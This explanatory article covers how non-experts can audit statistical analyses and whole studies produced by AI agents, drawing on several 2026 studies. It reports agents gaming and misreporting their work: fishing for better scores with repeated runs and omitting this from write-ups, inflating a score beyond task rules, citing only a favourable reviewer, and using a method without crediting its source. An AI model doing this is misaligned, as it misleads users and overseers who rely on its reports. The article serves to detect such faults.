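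Finding the choice that leads analyses to different results is more useful. For immigration, one important choice was whether to count the immigrants already living in a country or new arrivals. Counting existing immigrants strongly favoured negative conclusions, while counting new arrivals favoured positive ones. A non-expert can't say which measure is right, but can see that the answer depends on it and ask a specialist that one question.

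Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, which measures how unusual a reported result is among all acceptable analyses of the same data. It is twice the share of those analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. One human team's very strong negative result had an m-value of 0.03. Of the results the human teams reported, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked acceptable analyses at random.

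Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which personas generate the comparison. Adding an extreme anti-immigration persona would make extreme negative results look more ordinary, even though the data hadn't changed. A low m-value is a reason to ask why the author chose that analysis, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong, since an unusual analysis can be the best one.

### Shuffling the data

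A user can also test the whole search on data where the right answer is "nothing". The test works like this for the shop:

1. Copy the records and shuffle the rain column, so that each day gets the rainfall of some other day.
2. Give the copy to the agent in a new session, with exactly the same prompt as before.
3. Write down the p-value of the result it reports.
4. Repeat with 18 more shuffles, and compare all 19 p-values with the original one.

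If the agent keeps finding strong effects of shuffled rain, its original finding means very little. If the original p-value is lower than all 19 others, the finding has passed a real test, because luck alone would make it the lowest only one time in 20.

The agent has to repeat its search on each shuffled dataset, because the bias comes from choosing the program. If the user only reruns the final program on the shuffled data, the result will usually look reassuring, as it did when Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs on new trials.

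Shuffling can also expose a slant. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break the link between immigration and attitudes to welfare, the pro- and anti-immigration agents still differed by 0.8 percentage points, a gap that no real relationship could explain.

The shuffle has to preserve groupings and patterns over time in the data. If a study covers 46 countries, each with thousands of respondents who share one immigration figure, the user should shuffle the figures between countries, not between people. Rain comes in spells, and sales rise and fall with the seasons, so shuffling individual days makes the records look more random than they are. Shifting the whole rain column by a random number of days keeps the spells intact. A finding that passes this test may still have another cause. If the shop sells less in winter and winter is wetter, sales and rain will be related even if rain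 doesn't keep customers away.

#### Correcting for the search

Gunsilius and colleagues developed a more precise version for users who can run the agent hundreds of times. The user takes many random subsamples of the data, runs the agent's chosen program on each, and sorts them into two groups, those where the result looks at least as strong as the original and those where it looks weaker. The user then resets the agent, lets it analyse the subsamples from scratch, and counts how often it chooses the same analysis in each group. An agent that ignores the results when choosing an analysis should choose it equally often in both groups.

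GPT-6-Luna's analysis of welfare support had a p-value of 0.0123. The agent chose the same analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The corrected p-value weights these two rates by how often each kind of data would occur if there were no effect:

(0.0123 × 0.158) / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030

The result was still significant but weaker than the agent had reported. Its m-value was 0.23, which did not indicate selection.

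In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But it also missed many real effects, detecting the 6.2-point rise in employment about half the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. Choosing the analysis in advance is therefore better when possible. The correction also depends on the program doing what the agent says it does, so it won't catch coding errors.

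### Planting a known effect

Shuffled data show whether an analysis reports effects that don't exist. The user can also add an effect of known size to check that the analysis detects it. After shuffling the rain column, the shop owner could cut sales by 10% on every day now marked as rainy and give the file to the agent without mentioning the change. The analysis should report a drop of about 10%. If it reports a rise, a drop of 1% or no effect, either the program has a fault or the records are too few or too variable to reveal an effect of that size. The owner should make the change in the raw file so that the test also covers the steps that clean and combine the data.

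Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations show why it matters how large a reported effect is and where it appears, not just whether the agent finds one. When they planted the 6.2-point rise in employment, which also affected three related outcomes, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in all 99 trials, but in 12 of them it picked an outcome that the programme did not affect.

Some errors pass both tests. Suppose the shop is closed one day in ten and the program counts those days as zero sales. Shuffling the rain column spreads the closed days evenly between "rainy" and "dry" days, so both averages fall by the same proportion and the program still reports the planted 10% drop correctly. But if the owner actually closes only in storms, on one rainy day in five, and the shop takes £100 on every day it opens, the program will report average sales of £100 on dry days and £80 on rainy ones. That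 20% drop would easily exceed any drop in 19 shuffles, although rain made no difference on the days when the shop was open. A reanalysis that left out the days with no entry would find no drop.

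## Audits of research that AI agents carried out

The shop owner chose the question and knew the records. But an AI agent can run a whole study, from choosing the question to writing the paper, and its user may see only the finished paper.

Nobody knows how often papers produced by AI agents are wrong. Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott write that they did not know how good the papers were, because paying people to review them all would have cost too much. They have since scanned the papers with AI reviewers and were still analysing the results in September.

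### How often whole studies fail

An experiment in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides the closest thing to an error rate. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out social science studies with four datasets, from the widely used UK Biobank to population registers from Qing-dynasty China. They completed 280 runs, of which 200 formed the main comparison.

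In the 100 unconstrained runs, the agents worked alone from the question to the manuscript. In the 100 constrained runs, the model still suggested questions, criticised designs and wrote the text, but fixed code prepared the data and calculated the estimates. A person also had to approve the research question, the plan for showing cause and effect, and the decision to publish.

Three specialists graded every run on whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal claim was credible, and whether the text matched the results. Zhu and colleagues counted critical failures in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones.

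#### Flawed studies that don't count as failures

The same graders found that 35% of the constrained runs lacked a credible causal claim. A run should count as a failure if it has a critical defect on any of the three criteria, so the failure rate should be at least 35%.

A coding rule probably explains the gap. When the human approver refused to publish a study because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the refusal as a success, since the system had stopped the error before publication. If that rule does explain the gap, the failure rate leaves out at least 19 flawed studies among the 100 constrained runs.

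Counting withheld studies as non-failures makes sense for measuring how much bad research gets out. But the unconstrained agents had no way to withhold a study, and a system that withheld everything would have a failure rate of zero. On causal credibility alone, the share of failing runs fell from 69% to 35%, so the constraints roughly halved it. The headline failure rate fell by more than three-quarters, but part of that drop came from withholding flawed studies. The failure rate among published studies was also higher than the headline 16%. At least 19 studies were withheld, so the 16 failures were among at most 81 published studies, or about 20%.

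The graders were not told which kind of run they were reading, but a record that ended with a human refusal would have revealed it.

#### Who approved the studies

Zhu and colleagues call the approver "the human PI" (principal investigator, the researcher in charge of a project). They used graders who were economists or quantitative social scientists with PhD-level training, but they don't describe the approver's training. They also don't measure how long each decision took or test whether two approvers would have agreed. The experiment therefore can't show whether a non-expert approver would have stopped the same studies.

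The other 80 runs tested the fixed code and the human approvals separately, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Share of runs that failed | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

The right-hand column matters most to someone with no expert to ask. With fixed code, failures fell from 14 in 20 runs to 7 in 20 without any human approval, although the difference could still be chance. A user can get some of this benefit by having the agent run an established analysis program instead of writing a new one.

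### Faults that a careful reader can see

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorts the failures in 800 agent runs into 45 patterns. Zhu and colleagues use five broader types and assign each failed run to its most serious one. They did not test who could spot each type, but most of the types suggest what a reader would need:

| Main fault | Unconstrained runs | Constrained runs | What a reader needs |
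|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references or facts | 21 | 3 | A search engine |
| Text that doesn't match the results | 18 | 3 | The results tables |
| A question the data can't answer | 17 | 4 | The list of variables, and sometimes statistics |
| A weak case for cause and effect | 15 | 5 | Knowledge of the subject and of statistics |
| Faulty data handling or code | 1 | 1 | The code, and the ability to read it |

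In 39 of the 72 failed unconstrained runs, a careful reader with no training could probably have found the main fault. But correcting it would rarely have made the study sound, because 69 of the 100 unconstrained runs lacked a credible causal claim, and at most three of the 72 failures had one. An invented reference in an agent's paper is therefore a reason to distrust the rest of the paper.

#### References

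Anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, including papers written without AI. They searched for each title in two large databases and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar.

Such a search fails to find some real references because the software misreads the title or the databases don't list the source. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached about 12,700 references a month across the four collections they studied. Assuming that the trend continued to December, they projected a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025. The method can't identify which references are invented.

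Moderators at one large preprint server let through an estimated 78.8% of these invented references. When Zhao and colleagues compared biology preprints that had untraceable references with their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

The invented references are also spread across many papers, with a few in each. If one reference in a list of 50 is invented, a reader who checks five has a 10% chance of finding it, so checking them all is worthwhile. The reader still has to open each source to see whether it supports the claim.

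#### Numbers

Invented numbers seem to be less common than misplaced ones. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. Finding "84.2" in the agent's output therefore doesn't confirm a claim unless the label matches too. Most lay readers could make this check in the experiment with emissions tables.

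Failing to find the source of a number is only weak evidence that it has none. In *Beyond fabrication*, most of the claims that an automatic checker could not confirm did have a traceable source. The next step is to ask the agent for the exact file and row the number came from.

### Claims stronger than the logs

Some faults appear only in the *logs*, the record of what an agent ran and wrote while working, and not in the paper. The research group Epoch AI found several such faults when it asked two agents to invent a way of training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results.

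The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method slowed training, and Sol had inflated its score in a way the task didn't allow. With equal training time and only its permitted part, the method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

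Both write-ups implied success, but the agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely by chance. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. In the logs, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's left out its own.

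The write-ups also described the new mechanisms, which did little, at length and barely acknowledged the existing methods that the agents had drawn on. The problem was what the write-ups omitted, although Owen and Bye say that they were not directly untrue. Even a specialist could have missed the omissions without the logs, but an outsider who had them could have counted the training runs and compared the total with the number in the paper.

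#### Evidence that the agents ignored

Logs can also show whether an agent used the results it collected. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas. In one task, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a liquid by adding chemicals and observing what happened. Other tasks covered electrical circuits and machine learning, although Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* presents the work as a study of chemistry.

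The researchers had an AI model label the steps in a sample of the logs, 619 according to Science News. They compared its labels with human ones on 25 logs and found 95.7% agreement. The labels gave these rates:

| What happened | Share of logs |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored a result at least once | 68% |
| It made a claim that it never tested | 53% |
| It changed its view after contrary evidence | 26% |
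| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 26% that Science News reports as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence is a share of all the labelled logs, including any in which the agent met no such evidence. Agents therefore did not necessarily ignore contradictory evidence in the other 74%.

The 68% also doesn't measure how often the final answers were wrong. Agents ignored results most often (82%) in tasks with a set procedure, such as running a standard simulation, and these were also the tasks they performed best on. They ignored results less often (60%) in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses, yet even the best agent scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two of these tasks. Ignoring a result probably does less harm when the procedure is already known to work.

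The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, all much weaker than today's best, so the rates are out of date. The check is still useful, and an outsider can do a simple version of it by looking in the paper for the result of each experiment in the log and asking the agent about any that are missing.

Reading every log in full is rarely practical. A Princeton team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of a few long runs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's summary of the audit described next.

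### Faults that take a specialist

A paper can match its logs and still be bad research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the main question from each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

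In the paper that scored 1, the agent looked for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was designed for. It tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings. None helped, and the agent argued that no signal of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent made the same mistake as someone who declares the prime formula correct after 40 tests. A careful outsider could have questioned that reasoning, but it took a specialist to know which other signals were worth trying.

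The other paper was about ways to control the traits that language models display. David Africa, who graded it, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand and that heavy hedging made the findings hard to make out. An AI reviewer working for the agent noticed that one finding was true almost by definition. The agent had trained models on a harmless tone and reported that they did not start taking harmful actions.

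Both agents also abandoned promising ideas after tests that were too small. Suppose a detector is right 60% of the time and someone tests it on 20 cases, where guessing would be right half the time. The test has only about a one in eight chance of showing a significant difference from guessing. A report that the detector "did not beat chance" would be accurate but would give almost no evidence about whether it works. Readers can check how many cases a negative result is based on, but may need a statistician to judge whether that was enough.

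Rerunning the code would not have exposed these problems, because the agents supplied scripts that reproduced their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent anything. When they gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, it openly reported a negative finding, although the same model had left its reruns out of the write-up for Epoch AI. The difference may be due to the tasks, since Epoch AI asked for a better score and Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper.

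An outsider could have found many of the faults in the AI reviews that the agents requested while they worked. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Users should therefore ask for every review, including those the agent doesn't mention.

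Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The detailed criticisms are more informative than the scores.

#### Confounding

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. In one of Zhu and colleagues' constrained runs, the agent studied whether a type of health insurance made older people in China spend more on outpatient care. It used an advanced machine-learning method, and early drafts presented the link as causal. But poor health can lead people to retire, and people often moved onto this insurance around retirement, so poor health could explain both the insurance and the spending. The final version described only an association.

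Another run tested whether health insurance reduced inflammation by comparing rural residents, who had gained insurance, with urban residents. The method assumes inflammation would have followed parallel trends in the two groups without the insurance, but a standard test showed that the trends were already diverging before the insurance began. Early drafts understated this problem, and the human approver refused to publish the study. A non-expert might not know this test exists, but can still ask the agent which checks failed and whether the paper reports each one.

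#### Weak baselines and leaked answers

A new method has to beat a *baseline*, an existing method used for comparison, and a poor baseline makes almost any new method look good. In Kirgis and colleagues' study of traits, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. A reader can ask whether both methods had the same data, time and budget, but a specialist has to judge whether the rival was the strongest available.

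Test results also mean little if the answers have leaked, for example because some test cases were in the training data. Epoch AI had a related problem when it gave its task to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score with a method based on part of SDPO, but never mentioned SDPO as its source. Owen and Bye attributed most of the score to memory. A specialist might have recognised the method from the write-up. An outsider with access to the logs could have seen that Astra had searched the code for "SDPO", and could then have asked what the name meant.
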